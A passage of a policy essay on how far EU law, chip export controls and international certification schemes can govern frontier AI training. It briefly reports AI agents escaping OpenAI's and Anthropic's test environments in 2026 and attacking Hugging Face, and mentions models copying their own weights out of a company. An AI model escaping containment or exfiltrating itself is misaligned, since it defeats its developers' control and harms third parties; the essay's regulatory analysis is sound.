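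This is hard to reconcile with the exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before release. One possible reading is that a developer who sells a model in Europe must have managed the risks of training it, while a developer who never sells it has no obligations. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life starts with the large pretraining run. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

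The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model, with or without outside experts, and ask for access through an interface or to the source code. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's sale in the EU, or make the developer withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or up to €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million. The maximum is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million, or 15% of turnover, for a start-up with €100 million. Both are far larger than California's $1 million per violation.

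The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028, but left the frontier duties, the research exemption and the fines for model developers unchanged. It also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, stronger powers over products that a company builds on its own model. Officials can copy records, question staff and enter business premises, but only premises in the Union, and nearly all frontier training takes place elsewhere.

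### The Code of Practice

Because the Act states its duties in general terms, the Commission had independent experts draft a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers who sign it agree to set risk thresholds in advance, check a model at planned points during development and before release, use outside evaluators in most cases, and protect the weights from both insiders and hackers. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, including any in which a model copies its own weights out of the company.

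Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still obey the Act and, under Article 55, show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Signing does not give a company immunity. According to the recitals of the July amendment, such codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code by a formal legal act. The main benefit of signing is probably knowing what officials will ask for.

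### Three test cases

The EU AI Act fully covers a model that an American company trains in Texas and sells to customers in Germany, even if every server is in the United States. The company knows during training that it will have to account for the risks later, so the law can influence the run without an official present. The weak point is evidence. In an open letter summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, several civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and urge the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and evaluation results.

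If a company never sells its model and only its researchers in San Francisco use it, perhaps to design a successor, the EU AI Act does not apply because nothing reaches the European market. Whether the Act applies is less clear if staff in Dublin or Paris use the model too. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, cites a recital under which a model also counts as placed on the market if the developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Putting a system into service can include supplying it for the company's own use in the Union. The recital exempts some purely internal uses, but not for models with systemic risk.

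On this reading, the Act might cover a frontier model as soon as a company's European office starts using it, but the company could easily avoid that by keeping the model out of those offices. This is a serious gap. California's law is stronger on this point because it covers internal use.

Suppose a company in Beijing puts an open-weight model online for anyone to download. The EU AI Act covers the release if it is part of a commercial activity, which a company that also sells access to the model could hardly deny. The Act exempts open-source developers from some documentation duties, but not if their model carries systemic risk. On paper, the Chinese company therefore has much the same duties as OpenAI.

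The EU AI Act may have little effect on a foreign developer that releases open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, is below the Act's compute threshold for systemic risk despite its high scores. The European Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities and number of users, but it would often know too little to do so before the release. After the release, it could order the company to withdraw the model, but copies would remain on computers worldwide. A company with no staff or revenue in Europe could also ignore a fine. Alibaba, which sells cloud computing from data centres in Germany, has more to lose than a start-up with mostly Chinese customers.

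### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The agents that escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments in 2026 have made the research exemption a practical problem. In August the Commission used its new powers for the first time, asking leading developers for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). By mid-October it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November it followed up by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk's newsletter.

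On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December 2026, then, there were no formal proceedings and no finding that OpenAI or Anthropic had broken the law.

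Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, considers the existing Act adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Some lawyers disagree, including Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry, who argues that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thinks it is a stretch to say that a developer has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. An unnamed Commission official says the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but can enforce it once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU.

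On the wording alone, Scannell seems to have the better argument, at least for the unreleased research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The Act has no general clause that applies its rules to a model because of its effects, whereas South Korea's law has one for conduct abroad. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but this does not seem to help the Commission, because the Act defines such testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack anyone.

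The Commission may do better with a case about models already on the market. The exemption covers only work done before a model goes on sale, so it wouldn't protect a company that was testing a model it already sold in Europe. Both companies also sell other powerful models there, and the Commission could bring a case about those if the escapes exposed company-wide failings in security or risk assessment. Bloomberg's sources seem to have had a similar case in mind when they suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Timing is also a complication, because the attack on Hugging Face happened about three weeks before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, although the duties themselves had applied for almost a year.

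If the official's interpretation prevails, foreign developers will be held responsible for tests that cause harm in Europe. That would give them a strong reason to isolate test agents properly, but the Commission could act only after the harm had occurred. It still couldn't set conditions for training a model that stays inside the company and causes no harm.

### How much market access can achieve

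Companies can respond to European rules by withholding or delaying their products there. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment, and Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones about half a year after their American launch. These decisions had more to do with privacy and competition law than with the AI Act, but a developer could respond to a training rule in the same way. Europeans would then lose the product, and the company would train as before. Defenders of the EU's approach reply that the market is too valuable to abandon for long. Apple did eventually release its features in Europe, but Meta's 2025 licence for the multimodal Llama 4 models still excluded companies based in the EU.

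Whether a foreign developer complies with a rule depends largely on what the rule costs it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a developer has worldwide sales of €20 billion a year, including €4 billion in the EU. If better security, testing and paperwork cost €200 million, the company should comply if its profit margin in the EU is above 5%. Suppose instead that a rule delays each new model by six months, and the company expects to lose a quarter of its worldwide sales to faster rivals as a result. It would lose €5 billion in sales by complying but only €4 billion by leaving the EU. It would lose less by complying if its main rivals also sold in the EU and faced the same delay. Even so, the EU can use access to its market much more effectively to spread careful practices than to spread a long slowdown.

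The American government is another obstacle, because it treats many European digital rules as trade barriers. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminate against American technology companies. The threat is serious because Europe buys most of its AI chips and frontier models from American companies. The EU can answer that the Act applies equally to Mistral, and that it falls mainly on American companies because they build most of the frontier models. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission also demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites.

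The EU has so far not weakened the frontier rules in response to the pressure, and the July amendment left them intact. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Brussels hopes Washington will be more receptive after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections. The Commission could still yield to American threats less visibly, by not opening a case or by imposing a smaller fine.

The Act's most serious limitation is that it applies only when a company sells something. Developers that plan to sell must prepare during training, which partly addresses the problem. A fuller solution would make market access depend on how a company behaves throughout development, including with models it never releases. Drug regulators already do something similar. The US Food and Drug Administration inspects factories in India and China and can refuse imports from a factory that turns its inspectors away. The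 EU could likewise require any company that sells a frontier model in Europe to admit inspectors to its training sites and report on its internal models.

Such a law would cover the leading American developers for as long as they wanted European customers, but not a Chinese developer that sold nothing in Europe. Enforcing it would require far more inspectors with technical expertise, and the American government would have to tolerate European officials inside its most sensitive companies.

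## Using chip exports to spread rules

A Chinese developer that sells nothing in Europe can ignore European law, but it still needs AI chips, and most of the best ones come from companies in the United States and a few of its allies. Those countries can use export controls to decide who gets the chips. The controls require a government licence to send listed goods or technology to certain countries or buyers. Those countries could also offer chips to any country that adopts rules on training. The United States came closest to doing this in January 2025 and abandoned the attempt four months later. Since then it has mostly used its controls to limit China's computing power.

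### Where the leverage comes from

Nvidia, in California, designs most of the world's AI chips but owns no chip factories. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of them, along with the chips that Google and others design for themselves. To print the finest circuits, TSMC needs machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes those. The chips also need stacks of very fast memory, which come almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A country that wants to make competitive chips on its own has to reproduce what all of these companies do.

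Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, thinks the supply of AI chips is easier to control than nuclear materials. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), he points out that each of the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. He and his co-authors also estimated that the most advanced AI chips are roughly 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so a government can restrict them without restricting those used in phones or cars.

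### American law and foreign factories

American law can apply to a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a buyer in Shanghai, even if the chip never passes through the United States. The foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad that are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or that come from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. TSMC uses machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and chip designers nearly everywhere use American design software, so almost any advanced chip meets this test. Whether the chip then needs a licence depends on its performance, destination and buyer.

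In 2020 the United States used the rule against Huawei, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. In October 2022 the United States extended the rule to advanced AI chips bound for China. Foreign manufacturers have good reason to obey, since they could otherwise face fines and lose the American machines, parts and software their factories need.

The United States has also used the rule to get allies to adopt similar controls. In December 2024 it extended the rule to chip-making machines built abroad, but exempted Japan, the Netherlands and other countries that it expected to apply comparable controls. An ally with its own controls could therefore keep regulating its exporters itself.

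The rule works only if manufacturers know who their customers are. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a component that TSMC had made for a different Chinese company. The American government responded by telling chip factories to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless a trusted company vouches for it. A November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways around that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

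### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration released the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips almost anywhere, with exceptions that depended on the country. Eighteen close allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy nearly without limit. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most of the world, including Brazil, India and Poland, was in a middle group, whose purchases the rule capped.

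The caps used a unit called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Each country in the middle group could import 790 million TPP over three years, which works out as:

790,000,000 / (1,979 × 8) ≈ 50,000 H100s

Buyers in these countries had several other routes:

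| Route | Limit | Rough equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP per company per year | 1,700 |
| Country allocation | 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| Country allocation after a security agreement with the United States | Twice the normal allocation | 100,000 |
| Approved operator based in a capped country | 5.06 billion TPP over two years | 320,000 |
| Approved operator based in the United States or a close ally | 7% of its AI computing power in any one capped country, and 25% in all of them together | Depends on the company |

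An approved operator was a data-centre company that the American government had vetted. It had to meet the cybersecurity standard that US agencies set for cloud services holding their most sensitive unclassified data. It also had to guard its buildings, screen its staff and report on its chips. These requirements amounted to a training standard for foreign data centres, because they would have protected a model's weights during training. However, the rule did not require anyone to test a model or assess its risks, so a Brazilian company with a secure data centre could have trained a dangerous model there.

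The caps were also loose compared with the compute used to train some recent models. With 50,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, a country could have reached California's threshold in 58 days. A company that bought only the 1,700 chips allowed under the small-order exemption could have matched the estimated training compute of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in about 100 days. That figure covers only the final training run, and developers use a lot of compute on experiments first, but it suggests that a cap on chips can't hold back a capable developer for long.

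Allies objected to the ranking. The European Commission complained that only 10 of the EU's 27 members were in the top group, although goods move freely between all of them. Nvidia said the rule would damage American leadership, and Microsoft warned that capped countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. China had very few AI chips to sell them in 2025, so Microsoft's warning was a poor prediction for that year, though it might have come true later.

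On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Because the rule never operated, nobody knows how many data centres would have improved their security to get more chips.

### American policy in December 2026

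After that announcement, the Trump administration turned to separate deals with individual governments. It agreed with the United Arab Emirates on a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025 it allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. G42 had already removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments while seeking American partners, which is good evidence that access to chips can change how a foreign company behaves. But the public terms of the Gulf deals are about security and keeping chips from China, and don't appear to cover how anyone trains or tests a model.

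American policy on selling chips to China has changed several times. The Trump administration stopped exports of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). After a summit with Xi Jinping later that year, Trump said he would also allow sales of the much stronger H200. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), officials began judging H200 applications case by case in January 2026 and approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia had to bring the chips through the United States, which collected a 25% tariff on them.

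The head of American export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). He had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In the three months to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation. On 17 November the company's interim chief executive said that Nvidia had stopped shipping them, but did not say why.

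By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which was restricting imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. According to Reuters reports cited by AsiaOne, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter mainland China. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. The storage figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion, which would work out to $4,000 per chip, because an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars. Either Nvidia has not yet counted most of these chips as sold, or the storage figure is too high.

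The United States had left Chinese companies free to rent American chips in other countries while easing sales to China itself. In mid-November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule that it says is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements" in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. It also requires a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States.

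The law firm gives 19 November as the date the rule took effect. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports a 90-day delay, so data centres may have until February 2027 to comply.

The United States is also organising its partners. On 15 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine of them: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Early coverage, such as EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), counted eight. All ten signatories belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* puts its membership at 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Critics have called the group non-binding and unfocused.

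The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration agreed to identify and protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which draws on a State Department statement. Sensitive technology includes software, materials and manufacturing know-how whose theft or transfer could give a hostile state a military or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications. The declaration also calls for stronger enforcement of each country's own rules and proposes five working groups, including one on the security and resilience of AI.

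The declaration sets no common list of controlled goods and no binding limits on exports to China, as 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, notes. The State Department's account doesn't cover how signatories' companies train models. The declaration could still help with training standards, because the signatories now have a forum in which to add them.

### Belfield's plan: chips for countries with certified rules

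Belfield's plan would make a country's chip supply depend on how it regulates training. He expects states to build the plan's three parts over years or decades.

The first is a set of national regimes. A developer would tell its government before starting a frontier training run. As the risks grew, it would also have to submit a risk assessment and eventually get permission. Data centres would report how customers use their chips, and auditors would check the reports. Developers would have to meet stricter security standards over time. When Belfield wrote, in September 2024, no company met even the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Regulators could also demand more tests or more training before a model's release. A company that refused to cooperate couldn't get enough chips for a frontier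 run.

The second part is an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would write common safeguards, check that states and companies follow them, and help members share the benefits of AI. Belfield expects inspections to come last. The IAEA, founded in 1957, took 13 years to settle on its model inspection agreement. He would start with lighter checks, such as comparing what companies publish with what outside evaluators find.

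A Secure Chips Agreement would enforce the safeguards. Belfield borrows the idea from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to states that don't comply with IAEA safeguards. Members of the chip agreement would likewise refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. To stop smuggling, they would keep a registry of chips, which could begin with reports from only six companies. The last recorded owner would be responsible for a missing chip. Later chips might report their location or stop working without regular approval.

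Suppose Brazil wants to import 50,000 advanced chips. It would first pass a law requiring developers to notify the government of large training runs and assess their risks, and let the agency check that the law works. If the agency approved, the exporting countries would allow the sale and enter the chips in the registry. If Brazil later stopped enforcing its law, the exporting countries would block further sales.

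Belfield thinks only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to agree at first. They would have reason to take part, because a country with no rules could otherwise become a "compute haven", similar to a tax haven, and undercut their companies. Other countries would join to keep their supply of chips.

The sanction would take time to work, because Brazil's 50,000 chips would keep running after sales stopped. If they were H100s, they could still complete a run at California's threshold in two months. Belfield argues that states can't stockpile chips effectively because each generation is soon out of date, but that applies to a race to build the best model. His plan also assumes that capability will keep depending heavily on compute, and he concedes that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would weaken the case for it. Kimi K2.5's low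 training compute is the kind of evidence he had in mind.

The United States would not qualify under this plan. It has no binding federal rules on training, so an honest agency would have to refuse it certification. The United States, where Nvidia is based, could hardly demand binding rules from Brazil without having its own. Belfield was writing while President Biden's order on reporting large training runs was still in force. The United States would have to enact something like Amodei's outline before the plan could start.

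Cullen O'Keefe, an American lawyer who works on AI policy, proposed a similar bargain in July 2024. He called it Chips for Peace, after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, which offered countries civilian nuclear technology under safeguards. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI widely, and coordinate to stop outsiders from undercutting them, mainly through export controls on chips and cloud computing.

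Both plans start with the United States and its allies and let other countries join later. Belfield gives much more detail on inspections and chip tracking. O'Keefe puts more weight on sharing benefits, which matters politically because a country like Brazil may see little reason to accept supervision if all it gets is permission to buy chips. Belfield expects critics to call his agreement unfair, as they do the nuclear treaty, and the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent any limit on their chips.

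### When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia

Suppose a developer in Beijing rents 32,000 H100s in Malaysia for 90 days, enough to reach California's threshold. Its engineers can work from Beijing and download the finished weights. This was generally legal before the November rule and may have been common. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from export to China. An export lawyer told the outlet that the training may have taken place in data centres outside China.

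Under the November rule, the Malaysian operator needs a licence to import the chips and another if it provides significant compute to the Chinese company. An American cloud company in Malaysia doesn't need the first licence but apparently does need the second. The rule treats a subsidiary like its ultimate parent, so the Chinese company can't avoid it just by setting up a branch in Singapore. It might avoid the rule by using a front company that someone else owns on paper, or by spreading its work over several data centres so that none of them provides "significant" compute. A developer that needs only about 1,900 H100s, roughly the number it would have taken to train Kimi K2.5 in 90 days, would be especially hard to spot.

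But even perfect enforcement would not make the training safer. The rule is based on who the customer is, so a Chinese developer with excellent safety practices needs a licence, while an American company with poor ones does not. Under Belfield's plan, if Malaysia had a certified regime, the Chinese developer would have to notify the Malaysian authorities, assess the risks and protect the weights, like any other developer. Without such a regime, Malaysia would have few advanced chips to rent out.

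Belfield leaves open whether a certified country could rent chips to companies from an uncertified one. If rentals were allowed, China could get compute without accepting any rules at home, and the finished weights would end up in China. If they were banned, the plan would affect Chinese companies much as today's American rule does. A reasonable compromise might allow the rental but require the developer to accept outside evaluators for as long as it uses the model, though enforcing that in China would require the government's consent.

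The American approach also hurts third countries. According to Technopolis News, the investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, which gives some idea of how much business the affected data centres might lose too. Some of them could turn to other suppliers, but for now China's chip makers can't produce enough to replace Nvidia there.

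### Whether the controls defeat their own purpose

Smuggling has already weakened the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Epoch AI estimated that the total through the end of 2025 was 660,000 H100 equivalents. Smuggling no longer seems "relatively small and insignificant", as Belfield described it in 2024, although China could have bought far more chips without the controls.

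China's own production is growing from a low base. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the 910C, in 2026. A 910C is about 80% as fast as an H100, so that output would equal about 480,000 H100s, fewer than smugglers had probably delivered by the end of 2025.

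Critics say export controls push China to build its own chip industry, and that once it succeeds, the United States will lose both the Chinese market and its leverage. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, long argued that giving up the Chinese market was a disservice to the United States. Events since January partly support the critics. When the United States offered China the H200, the Chinese government held back most imports. The Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia.

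China, however, wanted its own chip industry before the controls. It set up a large state investment fund for chips in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a national goal in 2015. The controls probably strengthened that effort, especially by giving Chinese AI companies a reason to buy domestic chips they would otherwise have avoided, but they also deprived it of the best chipmaking machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype machine that produces extreme ultraviolet light, but that it had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If they are right, the controls will stay useful for several more years.

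It is less clear that the controls give the United States bargaining power over China. Chinese companies want American chips enough to smuggle them and rent them abroad. But their government would have to sign any agreement on training, and it has just turned down large quantities of Nvidia's H200 chips. It might respond differently to an offer of Nvidia's newest chips. China has leverage of its own, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need. In November 2025 the United States suspended one of its export rules for a year as part of a deal in which China suspended new limits on those metals.

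The controls also damage relations, as critics warn. The day after the San Francisco Declaration, China's foreign ministry said that countries should not form closed and exclusive circles in AI. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the signatories of politicising the supply chain. Such statements are predictable and don't prove that China would have cooperated otherwise. But a government would understandably distrust safety rules that come from the same officials who are trying to hold back its industry. Belfield answers that his agreement, unlike the present controls, would at least let China regain access by meeting a standard.

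Chips give the United States more influence over countries such as Malaysia, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, which want large data centres and have no other good supplier. Conditions on chip exports could keep these countries from becoming havens for unregulated training, even if China never joined an agreement on training standards. This influence will shrink as Chinese chips improve and as developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability.

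The United States would also have to be a more reliable partner. Between January 2025 and November 2026 it announced a worldwide licensing system, withdrew it, and then brought back licences for five countries. If Brazil were to spend three years building an inspectorate in return for chips, it would need some assurance that the next US administration would honour the deal.

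## Common safety standards and mutual recognition

A country that changes its laws in return for chips needs to know what those laws must contain, and its suppliers need a way to tell whether it enforces them. Both depend on some agreement between states about how developers should train frontier models. Governments use "coordination" for everything from a paragraph in a summit statement to a joint ceiling on compute, although these require very different things of a state.

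### Four kinds of coordination

Suppose Britain and Japan both worry that a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon. The easiest step is to agree on shared principles. The two governments declare that no frontier model should give such help, but each decides what to do about it, and a government that does nothing breaks no rule. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, for example, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and that they should work together to prevent it.

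Under shared technical standards, Britain and Japan would measure a model's danger using the same questions, number of attempts and techniques for getting past its refusals. Each country would still set its own limit for acceptable danger, so Japan could ban a model that Britain permits. Without shared standards, scores from two countries can't be compared. When American, British and Singaporean testers examined the same Llama model from Meta in November 2024, they found that small differences in method could change the results.

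Mutual recognition is more demanding than common standards because each state accepts the other's safety approvals as equivalent to its own. If British officials approved a model, a company could sell it in Japan without a second test, and Japan would be relying on British officials for the safety of its own people. The EU and the United States use mutual recognition for inspections of drug factories. Since 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has generally relied on European inspectors for factories in the EU, and European authorities rely on American inspectors for factories in the United States. The FDA first spent years assessing each member state's inspectorate individually.

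Joint limits on pace require the most of governments. Britain and Japan might both forbid training runs above some amount of compute until developers have safeguards that pass the biology test. Each would give up something its companies want and would lose out if the other cheated. Norway, Britain and the EU accept this kind of bargain when they agree every year how much North Sea cod their boats may catch.

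Governments issue hardly any safety approvals for frontier training that others could recognise, which is a more basic obstacle to mutual recognition than a lack of trust. Regulators in the EU and California don't approve models, and China vets AI services mainly for the content they might produce.

If mutual recognition required every member to accept every other member's approvals, developers would apply to the laxest regulator, so someone would have to check the regulators.

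### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states rather than companies or models. A state would qualify if it had adopted minimum standards and could reliably enforce them. Certified states would ban imports of products that contain AI from uncertified states or whose supply chains depend on it. They could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to uncertified states, the sanction that Belfield's later plan relies on.

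The standards could take many forms. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, each state would run three kinds of licence:

- a licence for each model trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP, for which the developer would describe the training method, data and hardware in advance and have the risks assessed
- a licence for each company that trains such models, which would depend on its security and its record of compliance
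- a licence for each data centre with more than about 1,000 AI chips, whose operator could not serve unlicensed developers and would have to report customers who train frontier models

Trager and colleagues give the compute figure only as an example and expect regulators to adjust it as algorithms improve. It is a tenth of the EU's threshold and would have covered DeepSeek's V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which the EU's threshold misses. The figure for data centres seems a little high by comparison. An operator with 1,000 H100s, just few enough to avoid needing a licence, could run them at 40% utilisation and within 29 days train a model large enough to require one.

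National regulators would carry out inspections. Trager and colleagues chose this partly to protect secrets, since an international inspector inside OpenAI could take its training methods home to a rival government. Some secrets might still leak. If a company found a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the compute, the IAIO would need to know in order to set its threshold sensibly, but telling it might also inform the company's competitors. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, which lets governments give sensitive intelligence to its head and a few trusted staff. They don't expect this to work every time.

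The best idea in the proposal is to make enforcement the default. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually also hurts the country that imposes the punishment, and each government would prefer that another one did it. Under a stricter version of the plan, a state could obtain a certificate only if its law already contained the trade bans, so governments would have to act to lift the bans rather than to impose them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this version would be harder to set up, and that if one large market left, others might follow.

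### What the plan borrows from airlines and banks

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, writes minimum safety standards for flying and leaves the licensing of pilots to national authorities. China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), assesses whether other countries' authorities meet ICAO's standards. If a country falls short, the FAA can stop all of that country's airlines from operating in the United States, however careful an individual airline is. An airline that wants to fly to the United States therefore has good reason to press its own government for competent inspectors, and Trager and colleagues hope an AI developer would do the same.

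They borrow a way to measure enforcement from the rules against money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets standards for how countries should stop criminals from moving money, and puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list. Its assessors examine whether a country has the right laws and judge its results against 11 outcomes.

The second check matters because a state can adopt the rules without enforcing them. Suppose a state copies all three AI licences into its law word for word and hires six inspectors, but none of them ever visits a data centre that is renting 20,000 chips to an unlicensed developer. An organisation that only read statutes would certify this state. The IAIO should refuse, because its assessors would look at how many data centres the inspectors had visited, whether the declared chips matched the chips sold, and whether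 anyone had ever lost a licence. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, lists failure to enforce the rules as a reason to deny a certificate.

The state could then hire more people or ask the IAIO to monitor its companies on its behalf. Trager and colleagues include this service mainly for small or poor countries, which can't each build a technical agency. The state would still have to impose the penalties itself promptly, or it would remain out of compliance.

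This works well for a government that lacks the means to enforce its rules, but less well for one that lacks the will, perhaps because the offender is its only successful AI company. Assessors can count a regulator's inspectors, but its willingness to enforce is harder to judge, because a regulator that reports no violations may oversee careful companies or may not be looking for violations.

Assessors would also find it hard to fail an important country. Other members would be very unlikely to cut off the United States, whose models and chips they all use. A halfway status like the grey list might help, since a warning is easier to issue than an embargo.

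The import ban would also be hard to enforce. Customs officers can't tell which model wrote the software in an imported car, and people can download open-weight models without going through customs. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods.

They also leave out AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services. They reasoned in 2023 that private companies did most frontier development, that the serious risks would appear first in those companies' work, and that arms control would take longer. A government could avoid the rules by moving its frontier training into the defence ministry.

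### Amodei's three steps

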